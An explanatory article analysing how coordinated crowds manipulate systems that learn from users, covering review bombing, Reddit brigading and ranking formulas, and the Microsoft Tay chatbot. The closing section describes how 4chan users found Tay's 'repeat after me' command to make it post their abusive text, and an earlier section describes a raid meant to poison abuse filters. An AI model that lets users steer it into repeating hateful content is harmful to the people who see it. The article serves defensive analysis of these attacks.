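# Coordinated feedback against systems that learn quickly from users: Microsoft Tay, brigading and review bombing

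## How memory length decides what a crowd can move

Coordinated feedback is the organised use of ordinary user input (chat messages, votes, ratings) to steer a system whose output depends on that input. In March 2016 Microsoft released an AI chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and CNNMoney (2016) reported that in less than a day it was posting praise of Hitler. In May 2024 players of the video game Helldivers 2, angry at a new account requirement from its publisher Sony, drove down the game's percentage score on the PC games shop Steam. They posted more than 330,000 negative reviews in three days, according to a SteamDB count reported by Game World Observer (2024).

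Crowds can influence many other systems in the same way. Shops average star ratings, forums rank posts by votes, marketplaces score sellers on past sales, and companies train language models on users' thumbs up and down. "Learner" here means any system whose output changes with user input, from a plain average of ratings to a trained model. A review bomb is a large number of negative reviews posted in a short time to lower a score. Brigading is when members of one community go together to vote or comment in another. A patient attack spreads manipulation over a long time so that no single step looks unusual. The participants mostly use the same rating, voting and comment features as everybody else. Their complaints may also be justified, as when the Helldivers players had a grievance about a product they had paid for.

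One defence is to make the system learn slowly, so that a few days of hostile input have little effect. This also delays its response to honest input, and for simple averages a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate the tradeoff.

### One rule for averages and trained models

Many systems that learn from users don't use machine learning. When Steam announced a second review score covering the last 30 days, it described its existing score as the percentage of all reviews that were positive. Steamworks' *User Reviews*, Steam's current documentation for developers, still describes a score for the last 30 days and one for the product's lifetime.

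In a lifetime percentage a new review counts for less and less as the pile grows. Other learners hold the weight of new input constant, and the simplest of these is the exponential average:

m(new) = (1 − a) · m(old) + a · x

Here m is the output, x is the newest input, and a is the step size, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the learner gives each new input relative to everything it held before. NIST's *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing*, a page in the American standards institute's statistics handbook, also gives the rule as the old value plus a times the error, which is the new input minus the old output. In its example, the average is 71.7, the input is 70 and a is 0.1, so the average moves a tenth of the way toward the input, to about 71.5.

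Trained models learn by a rule of the same form. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each parameter by a small step (the learning rate) times a measure of the current error. For a model with one parameter and a squared-error penalty, this is exactly the exponential average. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, train a small neural network to detect changes in a data stream, and each of its connection weights moves by the learning rate times the difference between the network's reconstruction and the data. In a large model, one input can shift many behaviours at once, by amounts that are not proportional to the input's size. The arithmetic of averages is therefore only a guide for language models, although it is exact for many rating sites.

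With a step size of a, an input that arrived k steps ago has a weight of a(1 − a)^k in the present output. After about 1/a steps, that weight has fallen to 37% of its initial value. This span is the time constant, τ (tau), and it measures memory length, or how far back inputs still noticeably affect the present output. A learner that updates once a day on a daily average, with a step size of 0.1, has a τ of about ten days.

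Rating sites more often use a window. A pooled window averages all ratings from a set number of recent days, counting each rating equally. A day-weighted average first averages each day's ratings and then averages the days, so each day counts equally however many ratings it received. A system with an update threshold instead keeps its output unchanged until a set amount of evidence has built up. Korycki and Krawczyk describe monitoring software of this kind, which starts training a replacement model in the background when the data pass a warning level and puts it into service only when they pass a higher one.

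A long memory, a small step size and a high update threshold all produce inertia, or slowness to change. Inertia reduces responsiveness, meaning how soon the output reflects a genuine change. A handy measure of responsiveness is the time the output takes to move halfway to its new value.

Designers often shorten the memory on purpose. *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017) recounts a scenario from the reputation-system researchers Sabater and Sierra, in which a user behaves reliably until his reputation is high and then begins to commit fraud. A system that gives recent evaluations more weight soon lowers his reputation. *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces* looks for the window length that makes honesty profitable for the seller under the widest range of conditions. Neither aim concerns organised crowds, but both can lead designers to choose a memory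 short enough for such a crowd to fill easily.

The Helldivers 2 review protest looked different at three memory lengths. Early on, MeinMMO's *Helldivers 2 receives thousands of negative reviews on Steam* reported that 83% of all the game's reviews were positive, as were 80% of those from the last 30 days. Of the 4,751 reviews that had come in on 3 May, 441 were positive, or about 9%. The lifetime score showed little sign of the protest. The two longer-term scores did not stay that high for long, since GamesRadar soon counted more than 145,000 negative reviews.

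### How far a group can push

Suppose that honest opinion averages g and that an organised group wants the output at h. The group supplies a fraction s of all the input in each period, its input share, and keeps this up for a time T. During the attack the average input is (1 − s)g + sh, a point that lies a fraction s of the way from g to h. The exponential average heads for that point and in each short interval dt closes a fraction dt/τ of the remaining distance. By the end of the attack the output has moved by

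s(1 − e^(−T/τ))

of the gap between the group's view and everyone else's.

The group's share of the input sets the maximum displacement, and the bracket gives the fraction of that maximum the group reaches in the time it has. If the attack lasts much longer than τ, the bracket is close to 1 and memory length gives almost no protection. If the attack is much shorter than τ, the bracket is close to T/τ and the displacement is about sT/τ, so doubling the memory roughly halves the displacement. A group that supplies half the input for two days moves a learner by 43% of the gap when τ is one day, 9% when τ is ten days, and 1% when τ is a hundred days.

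The same bracketed term describes how the output responds to a genuine change. If an update breaks a game and all its players think worse of it, then s = 1, and after a time T the output has covered 1 − e^(−T/τ) of the distance to the new level. It gets halfway after 0.69τ, which is about 17 hours, a week and ten weeks for the three learners just mentioned. For a short attack of length T, the peak multiplied by this halfway time is about 0.69sT, which doesn't depend on τ. A designer who increases τ to halve the peak of a given attack therefore doubles the time the output takes to get halfway to a genuine new level.

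The average takes longest to catch up when the true value keeps changing. NIST warns that simple exponential smoothing does poorly on a trend. Its example is a series that climbs from 6.4 to 22.4 over ten readings. Even with a step size of 0.3, which is not small, the forecast for the tenth reading is only 15.4. If a game got a little worse with every update, its score would be too high for the same reason.

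A system that relies on inertia alone can therefore distinguish an attack from a change of opinion only by how long it lasts and how large a share of the input it makes up. Inertia can even help the attackers. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that hostile data may arrive during a genuine change and slow the learner's adjustment, or cancel it. If a group with share s keeps voting for the old level after everyone else has moved, the output covers only (1 − s)(1 − e^(−T/τ)) of the distance to the new level. A seller who buys praise after a bad batch of goods benefits from a long memory because it slows the fall in his rating.

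### Two worlds with the same data

A more sophisticated formula cannot avoid this problem using the ratings alone. The site could receive the same stream of thumbs up and down in two different situations. In one, half of a game's players have turned against it since an update. In the other, nobody has changed their mind, but an organised group is supplying half of the ratings. Any formula that uses only the ratings gives the same output in both cases, but the correct outputs differ by half the gap, so the site's number must be wrong by at least a quarter of the gap in one of them.

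*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains that if half of a dataset is real and the fake half has the same distribution shifted by some large amount, it is impossible to tell which half is real. An algorithm can instead return a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. Someone can then carefully check a small sample of the data and use it to choose from the list. The number of verified points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a few ratings known to be genuine could in principle be enough to choose between conflicting sets of thousands. However, the chosen answer can be no more accurate than the best one on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only coarse lists, so the final answer stayed coarse even when trusted data was used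 to pick the best entry.

The more encouraging results of Charikar and colleagues depend on structure that ratings mostly lack. In data with many dimensions, false points that shift the result a lot tend to look different from the real ones, and an algorithm can separate them as a cluster. A hostile thumbs-down looks the same as an honest one, so the information to tell them apart has to come from elsewhere, such as a proof of purchase, the age of an account, the page a voter came from, or the text of the review.

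Research on changing data streams has met the same problem. Korycki and Krawczyk state that existing detectors of change could not tell a real shift from an injected one, and that a learner which treats everything unfamiliar as hostile will never adapt. Attacks in which the false data form a coherent pattern are especially hard for such detectors because tests for outliers do not catch them, and a crowd with a shared complaint produces such a pattern. Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector learns what the stream normally looks like, and they report that it performed well in experiments. But they assume that a real change becomes more and more common in the data, while attacks tend to come and go and make up a small part of the input. Their approach therefore also depends on duration and share, and a large and persistent enough organisation would violate the assumption.

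*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes corrupted feedback as a special case of an environment that changes over time. Algorithms for changing environments can therefore handle corruption, though with weaker guarantees than algorithms designed for corruption alone. The stronger guarantees require assuming that, apart from the corruption, the environment does not change.

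### The peak and the total

When the attack stops, the displacement falls to 37% of its previous value over each period of length τ. The displacement summed over time, as a fraction of the gap, is sT − sτ(1 − e^(−T/τ)) during the attack and sτ(1 − e^(−T/τ)) afterwards. The terms in τ cancel, so the total is sT whatever the memory length.

In an exponential average with step size a, an input has weight a on the first day, a(1 − a) on the second, a(1 − a)² on the third, and so on. These weights always add up to 1, so a smaller step size spreads the influence of a hostile rating over more days without reducing the total. If a day on which the output fully matches the group's view counts as one full-distortion day, and a day on which it is halfway there counts as half of one, then a group that supplies half the input for two days causes one full-distortion day in total, whatever the step size.

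Inertia therefore lowers the peak and lengthens the tail. Where harm is proportional to displacement, the total harm stays the same. If every point off a score drives away the same number of buyers, a shop that slows its average loses as many buyers, but later. Where harm depends on crossing a level, as when a post reaches a front page or a game's label flips from "positive" to "mixed", moderate inertia can be worse than very little. Suppose that harm starts at a displacement of 5% of the gap. The two-day attack with half the input keeps a learner with a τ of one day above that level for about four days. With a τ of ten days, the learner stays above it for nearly seven, because the peak still exceeds 5% and the tail is longer. The output stays below the level throughout only if τ is about 19 days or more.

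A similar sum appears in the theory of bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among several options and learn from the payoff of each choice. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018), which cites fake reviews and click fraud as motivation, measures an attack by adding up the largest alteration the attacker makes in each round. Its algorithm performs worse in proportion to this total. The paper also proves a lower bound, which shows that any algorithm that does as well as possible on clean data must suffer this proportional loss.

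There can also be a threshold in the share of input that attackers supply. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) tests a system in which AI agents rate one another, and has some of them give honest peers a rating of zero. While these attackers were a minority, they caused almost no false alarms about honest agents, because honest ratings still dominated the evidence on each. Beyond that point, the system degraded sharply. The same tests showed that the gradual decay of old ratings can look sudden. The software applies the decay whenever someone reads a score live but stores the result only when a new rating comes in, so a reader with a saved copy sees no change for a long while and then a single jump.

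### A flood of 30,000 ratings

An example with round numbers shows how much the kind of average matters. A product receives 1,000 honest ratings a day. A group then adds 15,000 hostile ratings a day for two days, while the honest ratings continue. A pooled window of 30 days then holds 30,000 honest ratings and 30,000 hostile ones, so the hostile share peaks at 50%. The other rows are calculated in the same way, and the total is the sum of the hostile shares at the end of each day until the flood has left the window. The last column covers the case where all users change their minds at once and keep rating at the usual pace.

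| Learner | Peak hostile share | Total, in full-distortion days | Halfway time for a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled window, 7 days | 81% | about 6 | 3.5 days |
| Pooled window, 30 days | 50% | about 15 | 15 days |
| Pooled window, 365 days | 8% | about 28 | 182 days |
| Day-weighted average, 30 days | 6% | about 2 | 15 days |

The totals for the pooled windows rise with memory length, towards a limit of 30, the number of days the site would normally need to collect 30,000 ratings. The hostile share cannot exceed 100%, so once a group has 81% of a short window, its further ratings add little to that share. In a 365-day window the share stays far below 100%, so further ratings still add to it substantially, and they count for a year. Moving from a 7-day to a 365-day pooled window cuts the peak to a tenth and more than quadruples the total, but the site then takes 52 times as long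 to reflect real changes.

Day-weighting does much better here without lengthening the halfway time. The group submits 15,000 of the 16,000 ratings on each of its two days, a share of 94%, but two days make up only two thirtieths of the score. The peak is therefore 6%, and the total is 94% of two days, which matches the formula sT. The total would be the same for a day-weighted window of any length. Day-weighting also removes the advantage of sheer volume, since 150,000 hostile ratings in those two days would have raised the peak by less than half a percentage point.

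A window that counts ratings instead of days, like the fixed number of past transactions in *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, drops old ratings faster when new ones arrive faster. A window of the last 7,000 ratings covers a week in normal times. If a flood of hostile ratings brings the next 7,000 in ten and a half hours, the window is 94% hostile by the end of that time. An exponential average that updates at every rating has the same weakness, because a group that rates faster also makes older ratings lose weight faster.

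Weighting days equally has drawbacks of its own. On a quiet day with 20 honest ratings, 180 hostile ones make up 90% of the day's ratings and shift a 30-day day-weighted score by 3% of the gap. In a pooled window that otherwise received 1,000 ratings a day, they would shift it by about 0.6%. A sudden rush of honest ratings from buyers who have all just found the same fault also counts for no more than an ordinary day. And day weighting protects only against bursts. If the group spreads its 30,000 ratings over 30 days, at 1,000 a day, the day-weighted peak rises from 6% to 50%, so slow attacks need separate treatment.

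Uniswap, a currency exchange that runs as software on a blockchain, offers time-weighted average prices, which are closely related to the day-weighted average. According to its guide for developers, the cost of manipulating one is roughly proportional to the length of the averaging period. *TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) questions this, describing an attack that is confined to a single block, the batch in which a blockchain records transactions, and costs less than the sustained attack previously assumed. Ratings have a safeguard that prices lack because they are bounded. A price can go very high for a moment and drag an arithmetic mean up with it, but a day of ratings can be at most 100% hostile, so it can never move a 30-day day-weighted score by more than a thirtieth of the gap.

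### New learners, and rules that wait

All of this assumes that the learner has past data to draw on. A new product has none, so its nominal memory length doesn't matter at first. If the 30,000 hostile ratings arrive in the first two days on sale, a 365-day pooled window holds only 2,000 honest ratings, and the hostile share is 94%, compared with 8% for a product with a year of history. The share is still 50% at the end of the first month. Over the year, this adds up to about 77 full-distortion days instead of 28.

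This is the cold start problem, and inertia makes it worse. An exponential average needs a starting value, commonly the first input. With a step size of 0.01, that input still carries 37% of the weight after a hundred more have come in. The average therefore moves slowly away from its starting value, even if an attacker chose it. Designers can blunt an early attack by, for instance, starting each product with a few thousand imaginary ratings at the shop's average. But this slows the rise of an excellent new product's score, and the fall of a bad one's, by the same amount. A chatbot has the same problem on its first day in public, to whatever extent it learns from its users.

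A persistence rule is an update threshold expressed in time. The output moves only after the input has stayed at a new level for a set period P, so an attack shorter than P has no effect on it. An exponential average fed with daily scores needs a τ of about 37 days to keep the two-day flood under 5% of the gap, and it then takes more than three weeks to get halfway to a real change. With a three-day persistence rule, the flood doesn't move the output at all, and a real change appears in full after three days.

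The persistence rule has a drawback if the group keeps going for four days. The exponential average is then off by about 10% of the gap, while the persistence rule switches on the third day and puts the output 94% of the way to the group's view. The output returns only after three days of normal ratings, so it is wrong for four days and the total is again sT. The total is therefore zero for attacks shorter than P and the full amount for longer ones. The median of the last 30 daily scores behaves much like a persistence rule of about 15 days, since a hostile level must fill half of the window before it becomes the middle value.

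A waiting rule also makes it easier to hide a real change. If the count restarts whenever the input returns to its old level, a seller's friends can stop a three-day rule from ever acting by swamping the input on only one day in every three. Even without interference, the rule delays the response to every genuine change by the full period, however urgent the change is. If an update begins to erase players' saved games, a shop with a three-day rule keeps showing buyers the old score for three days.

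## Brigading on sites that rank by votes, 2005 to 2019

On a forum that ranks by votes, every post has the cold start problem. Its first few votes determine where it appears, which affects how many people see it and can vote next. Reddit, founded in 2005, works this way. Its users submit links and text to thousands of topic communities called subreddits, and each registered user can vote a post up or down once. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cite a rule of thumb that about 90% of people on social sites only read, so the other 10% or so choose what everyone else sees.

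Early votes are therefore valuable to any organised group. On Digg, another news site of the period, only users with many friends could hope to get a story onto the front page, because their friends supplied the first votes. On Reddit, a brigade often starts with a link from one subreddit to a discussion in another.

### Reddit's "hot" formula

Reddit used to publish its code, including the formula for its "hot" order. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, reduces it to

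hot = log₁₀(U − D) + t / 45,000

U and D are the numbers of upvotes and downvotes, and t is the submission time in seconds since a fixed moment in December 2005. A newer post has a larger t, so it starts above older ones. The order would be the same if the formula instead subtracted each post's age in seconds divided by 45,000.

Going from 10 to 100 net votes raises the logarithm by 1, which offsets 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) of age. A post with 100 net votes therefore ties with one that has 10 and went up 12.5 hours later. mitodl's *Sorting*, a note by MIT developers who reused Reddit's code, gives the same interval. Every tenfold increase has the same effect, so the nine votes that take a post from 1 to 10 raise its score as much as the 9,000 that take it from 1,000 to 10,000.

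Miller also shows that the formula ranks posts in the same order as their net votes multiplied by e^(−age/τ), with τ = 5.4 hours. This is the same decay as in the exponential average, except that age is measured from when the post goes up rather than from when each vote comes in. A post has to double its net votes every 3.8 hours to keep its place against a stream of newer posts with a steady score.

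An earlier version was much easier to attack with downvotes. In the copy preserved in *Reddit ranking algorithm* (alfg, 2012), the time term was added only if a post's net votes were above zero. At zero it was dropped, and below zero it was subtracted. For a post from April 2012 the term was about 4,470, while a tenfold lead in votes was worth 1, so a single downvote that cancelled a new post's only upvote put it below every post with a positive score, however old. Alfonso, in *Is this voting quirk Reddit's worst flaw or its greatest strength?*, reported that two programmers had found the problem and that Reddit's administrators were not acting on it. The version that Miller analysed in July 2015 had recently been changed so that the sign of the net votes affected only the vote term. Equally old posts with net votes of 1, 0 and −1 then ranked equally, so one hostile vote did not move a new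 post.

A small group's influence on rankings depends on how busy the subreddit is. Vice's *Researchers apologize for gaming Reddit with fake accounts* describes a team that easily put posts on the front page of r/netsec, a computer security community, but had less success in the busier r/worldnews. There, the team still lowered a post's score from 70 points to 30, which under the hot formula has the same effect as submitting the post 4.6 hours earlier.

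Reddit's current ranking is proprietary, so Chan, Choi and colleagues, in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, studied it from outside. They recorded r/popular, a sitewide feed of trending posts, every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023. In a sample of 10,000 posts, the number of comments and the most recent votes and comments best predicted whether a post stayed near the top. Among similar posts, those with more than 11 comments in the previous ten minutes had about 11% higher odds of moving up by the next snapshot. Posts that moved up then drew comments about 8% faster. The share of toxic or removed comments made little difference to movement, so a brigade that argues in the comments may raise the post it objects to. Sherwood News' *Reddit is quietly changing the way its homepage works* reports a further change since then.

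### What one false vote does

Votes can also attract votes directly, because people see a score before they add to it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in a randomised experiment, published in 2013 as *Social influence bias*. On an unnamed news site similar to Reddit, they gave some new comments one false upvote, gave others one false downvote, and left the rest alone. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments. The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and the final scores of these comments were 25% higher on average.

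False downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes but also prompted other users to upvote, and Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the two reactions cancelled out in the long run. Duncan Watts, a researcher on social influence who was not involved in the study, suggested to MIT News that the difference between the effects of upvotes and downvotes might come from a general habit of positive voting on that site. The herding after upvotes appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT or general news.

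Glenski and Weninger point out that the site ordered comments by time, not score. The false upvote didn't make a comment easier to find, so the rise must have come from people's reaction to the number itself. On Reddit, a vote also changes a post's position, and their experiment there gave a different pattern. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program randomly gave each of 93,019 new posts an upvote, a downvote or no vote, and read the score four days later. Excluding the program's own vote, the upvoted posts finished 11% higher on average than untouched ones, and the downvoted posts 5% lower. In a parallel experiment on about 96,000 comments, a false downvote cut the final score by 37%, while a false upvote had no significant effect on the average.

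Reddit users did not fully correct the false downvotes. Glenski and Weninger suggest that a single downvote may have been enough to drop a comment out of the 200 that Reddit shows by default in a large discussion, so that few people would see it and vote it back up.

Under the hot formula, an 11% higher score raises a post's rank only as much as posting it about 34 minutes later would, though that gain came from one vote. The 11% is also an average over very uneven scores. At least half of all posts ended with a score of 2 or less, and the false vote mattered most among posts that did well. Posts with a false upvote were 24.6% more likely than untouched ones to reach 2,000 points, but a false downvote did not reduce a post's chance of a very high score. Neither experiment tested a brigade, so it is unknown how the effect grows with fifty or five hundred votes.

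### Who starts the conflicts

Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, looked for brigades in Reddit data from January 2014 to April 2017. They collected 137,113 links from a post in one subreddit to a post in another. For each link, they counted comments on the target post by members of the linking subreddit in the 12 hours before and the 12 hours after, and compared the increase with that on a similar post that had not been linked. Comments on the unlinked posts rose by a factor of 1.6 on average, so they counted any larger increase as a mobilisation. About 16% of the links (22,075) met this threshold.

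A classifier trained on human judgements then labelled the linking posts as negative or neutral, leaving 1,809 negative mobilisations. In testing, about one label in five was wrong, so this count is approximate. The data cover comments but not votes, so a brigade that only voted would not appear in them.

Fewer than 1% of the communities started 74% of the negative mobilisations, and fewer than 0.1% started 38%. Some of this concentration may reflect size, since large communities have more people to post links. Communities in conflict, such as r/conspiracy and r/worldnews, tended to discuss similar subjects from different viewpoints. Very active members usually posted the links, but the members who followed those links to the target community were less active in their own community than comparable members who didn't.

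In the target discussions, moderators removed about 20% of comments, compared with 0.8% in similar discussions without a link. Kumar and colleagues also compared activity in the 30 days before and after the argument. They found that the defenders (members of the target community who had commented in the discussion) posted less in their own community afterwards, while the attackers posted more there, which they call colonisation. Defenders were more likely to remain active if they had replied directly and angrily to the attackers instead of talking among themselves. This is a correlation, and some communities might have more committed members who both argue back and stay.

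In *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit*, Datta and Adar (2018) mapped conflicts between subreddits from the way subreddits reward and punish individual users. They suggest that antagonism may be more widespread than studies of particular communities imply. They also found that the focus of conflict shifts over time, so although a short list of hostile communities to watch or ban would make a site much easier to defend, the list would need constant revision.

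### Raids from 4chan

A brigade can also come from another site, where the target's operators cannot see the link. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) examined raids from /pol/, a political board on the anonymous forum 4chan. Users would post a link to a YouTube video with a hint that others should harass its maker. Explicit calls for raids broke the board's rules, so a search for such calls would have missed many raids. The paper instead compared the timing of posts in 10,809 threads with the timing of comments on the 19,568 videos linked from them.

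For 14% of the videos, commenting peaked while the thread was active. The comparison period ran from ten thread lifetimes before the link to ten after, so about 5% of randomly timed peaks would have fallen while the thread was active. But people also link to videos that are already attracting attention, and the researchers accept that a peak alone doesn't prove a raid.

The stronger test slides the timestamps of the thread's posts along those of the video's comments to find the shift, or lag, at which they match best. If people are posting in both places in the same bursts, the lag is close to zero. Videos with more hateful comments during the thread than before it had significantly smaller lags. Videos that shared many commenters with another video also tended to be closely synchronised with their threads, as one would expect if the same accounts took part in several raids.

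Timing and shared accounts provide information that votes alone lack. However, the method needs data from both sites, and a pattern appears only after enough of the raid has happened, so it is better suited to removing a raid's effects afterwards than to preventing them. *TUBERAIDER* (2023) extends the idea to identifying which community a raid came from, using more than a million YouTube videos linked from 4chan and Reddit.

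One raid targeted learning systems themselves. In September 2016, after Google announced a machine-learning tool against abusive comments, a /pol/ thread called on users to replace racial slurs with the names of technology companies, so that filters would fail or start blocking ordinary words. On the day of the thread, use of the word "google" on the board rose to more than five times its usual rate, but the burst ended within four days. On Twitter, the campaign's most popular hashtag appeared in only 5 of 3 million sampled tweets on its busiest day, an input share of less than two in a million. A share that small would hardly have changed a filter that averaged over all tweets, even one that used only very recent tweets. But the raiders supplied nearly all the input for a newly invented hashtag, so a filter that learned the meaning of each term separately could have learned the meaning they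 gave it.

### Why slower decay would make it worse

The hot formula favours newer posts, which limits how long a brigade's votes can keep a post up. Fifty organised upvotes on a post with 10 net votes offset 9.7 hours of ageing, so by the next day newer posts have overtaken it. But most of the harm happens in those hours, because posts in Chan and colleagues' sample spent an average of only 6.1 hours in the top 100. A gain of a few hours can therefore cover most of a post's time in front of a large audience.

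Slower decay would not help. If the formula divided by 450,000 instead of 45,000, the same fifty votes would gain the post 97 hours, or about four days, and it would be harder for fresh news to displace old news. Unlike an established product, a new post has no older honest votes to dilute the brigade's, so slower decay only makes the brigade's votes count for longer. Designers have tended to choose faster decay instead. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) compares two versions of the code behind the technology forum Hacker News and finds that articles drop off faster in the newer one.

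Raising the update threshold has a larger effect. Lemmy's *About ranking*, a design note for an open-source forum, adds 3 to every score so that a new item with fewer than three downvotes still ranks as new. Miller proposes a different formula for Reddit and notes that larger constants in it would make the site rank posts with few votes more cautiously. The table shows how much a post would gain from fifty organised upvotes under Reddit's published formula, and under a version that first adds 100 imaginary votes to every post.

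| Net votes before the brigade | Gain, published formula | Gain, with 100 imaginary votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 100 | 2.2 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 1,000 | 16 minutes | 14 minutes |

The imaginary votes also slow the rise of posts that earn their votes honestly. Suppose an important story collects 100 net votes an hour. Under the published formula, it needs 10 votes to gain a 12.5-hour lead over an equally new post with no votes, which takes six minutes. With the imaginary votes, it needs 900, which takes nine hours.

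Miller proposes ranking posts by the proportion of upvotes instead of the difference between upvotes and downvotes. If a post has 50 of each, 50 more upvotes raise it as much as being posted 21 hours later would under the published formula, but have the effect of only about an hour and a half under his. His formula also gives a story with 3,000 upvotes and no downvotes a lead of only 1.2 hours over an equally new one with three upvotes, and Miller concedes that it would move exceptional stories down the ranking too quickly.

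Adjusting the decay cannot undo effects outside the ranking. The final scores in Glenski and Weninger's experiment still differed after four days, and Reddit lets readers sort the past month's posts by total score. In The Next Web (2017), the public relations firm Hack PR described how bought upvotes helped make its client's story the most popular post on r/politics. The firm claimed that more than 50 media outlets covered the story within days. A company selling publicity has reason to exaggerate that figure, but press coverage remains after a post leaves the front page.

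### Hidden scores, delays and outside links

Hiding a post's score for its first hours targets the herding that Muchnik and colleagues measured. Glenski and Weninger describe an earlier comparison by Wu and Huberman of two sites, one of which hid previous ratings until the user had voted. Opinions on that site followed regular patterns, while on the site that showed ratings they became either neutral or polarised. Hiding scores need not delay news, since the ranking can still use them. But this means a brigade on Reddit can still make a post more visible, and Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the gain from a false upvote on a post to that greater visibility. Hiding scores may also prevent users from correcting unfair downvotes, because they can no longer see them.

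Delaying the effect of votes on the ranking gives honest votes time to dilute the organised ones. Suppose two new posts each receive 20 honest net votes an hour, and a brigade gives one of them 50 more at once. Without a delay, that post immediately gets an advantage of about 21 hours over a post with a single vote. If the ranking ignores all votes for the first two hours, the posts have scores of 90 and 40 when votes begin to count, and the advantage is 4.4 hours. The delay also keeps genuine stories, including news of emergencies, off the front page for up to two hours longer.

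During the delay, the site has to order new posts in some other way. Glenski and Weninger cite an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which random order produced the least biased ratings but risked showing readers a lot of dull material. If readers lose interest, they cast fewer honest votes to dilute the false ones. A short delay may also achieve little, because in Glenski and Weninger's experiment a false vote cast an hour after posting changed the final scores of posts about as much as an immediate one, although the effect on comments had largely faded by then.

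A site can also discount votes from people who arrived through an outside link. Reddit encouraged a voluntary version, the "no-participation" link, which let people who did not subscribe to the target subreddit read but not vote or comment. A hostile poster has little reason to use it. A compulsory discount would be harder to avoid, but it has less effect because the ranking uses the logarithm of net votes. If each of fifty outside votes counts for half, a post with 10 net votes still gains 6.8 hours instead of 9.7. Reducing the gain to 2.2 hours requires a weight of one tenth. A genuine story that gets half its early votes through links from elsewhere would lose 3.8 hours of freshness if the site ignored those votes altogether.

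It would also shut out many people who meant no harm. Kumar and colleagues counted 20,266 neutral mobilisations, about eleven for every negative one. People who followed neutral links became more active in the community they visited, and the activity of its existing members did not decline significantly. Moderators did not remove significantly more comments than usual. Such links can be an important way for a small community to find new members.

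A discount that applied only to hostile links would avoid most of this drawback, but the site would have to recognise those links early. Kumar and colleagues built a model that predicts, as soon as a link is posted, whether it will mobilise people. Given one link that mobilised people and one that did not, the model ranks the first higher 76% of the time. That is accurate enough for alerting moderators, but automatic penalties based on it would produce many mistakes. The model also doesn't predict whether the people who come will be hostile.

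## Microsoft Tay, March 2016

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search team released Tay on 23 March 2016, presenting it as a chatbot that learned from conversation. A crowd could change what such a bot said, whereas a brigade on a voting site changes a post's position and score. Tay imitated an American girl of about 19, and Microsoft intended it to entertain 18- to 24-year-olds on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in the 16 hours from its first message to its last, an average of 100 a minute.

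There is little evidence that Tay learned anything from the trolls who talked to it, although it has become a standard example of a learning system corrupted in that way. Learning more slowly could have helped only if Tay's offensive posts were learned from users rather than copied from text they dictated.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, reconstructed the events from tweets and from posts on /pol/, the 4chan board that also raided YouTube videos. The first thread about Tay appeared there at 11:00. For almost six hours, the board's users sent Tay provocations more or less at random, and Thomas saw no sign that they knew how it worked. Some of Tay's replies amused them, but Thomas judged that the users had not corrupted the bot by then.

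The crowd took most of a working day to find Tay's "repeat after me" command. A Twitter user stumbled on it at about 16:50. If someone wrote the phrase, Tay replied in agreement and then posted that person's next message as its own. Instructions appeared on /pol/ at 16:55, with an example showing that the command worked.

By the evening Tay's account contained racist abuse and praise of Hitler. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* reported that Microsoft removed many of the offensive tweets and blocked users who had provoked them. Tay signed off shortly after midnight. Its last message was that it needed sleep after so many conversations. If Thomas's times and Quartz's are in the same time zone, Tay launched at about 8:00, 16 hours before it signed off. The first /pol/ thread would then have appeared three hours after the launch, and the command would have been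 public for about the last seven hours.

Microsoft apologised on 25 March and said that it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users, but Tay returned five days later. Fortune (2016) reported on 30 March that the bot was posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft made the account private and told CNBC that it had put Tay online by accident during testing. The repeated tweets mentioned Tay's own username, so the bot may have been replying to itself with a stock message meant for users who wrote too quickly, in which case this second failure did not require hostile users.

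### What Microsoft disclosed

Microsoft's early statements suggested two explanations for Tay's behaviour. On 24 March a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay’s commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The spokesperson's wording could describe the misuse of a single feature. But in an emailed statement quoted by Snopes (2016), the company called Tay a machine learning project and said that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns".

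Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote the company's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He said that a group of people had made a coordinated attack in the first 24 hours and had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He said Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering, run studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested the bot, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Its engineers were working on the vulnerability.

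Lee did not identify the vulnerability, mention "repeat after me", or say whether abusive messages from some users had changed what Tay wrote to others. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, noted that Lee had not explained the oversight. A specific vulnerability that engineers can fix sounds like a faulty command, but Lee also wrote that AI systems feed off both positive and negative interactions with people, which sounds like learning.

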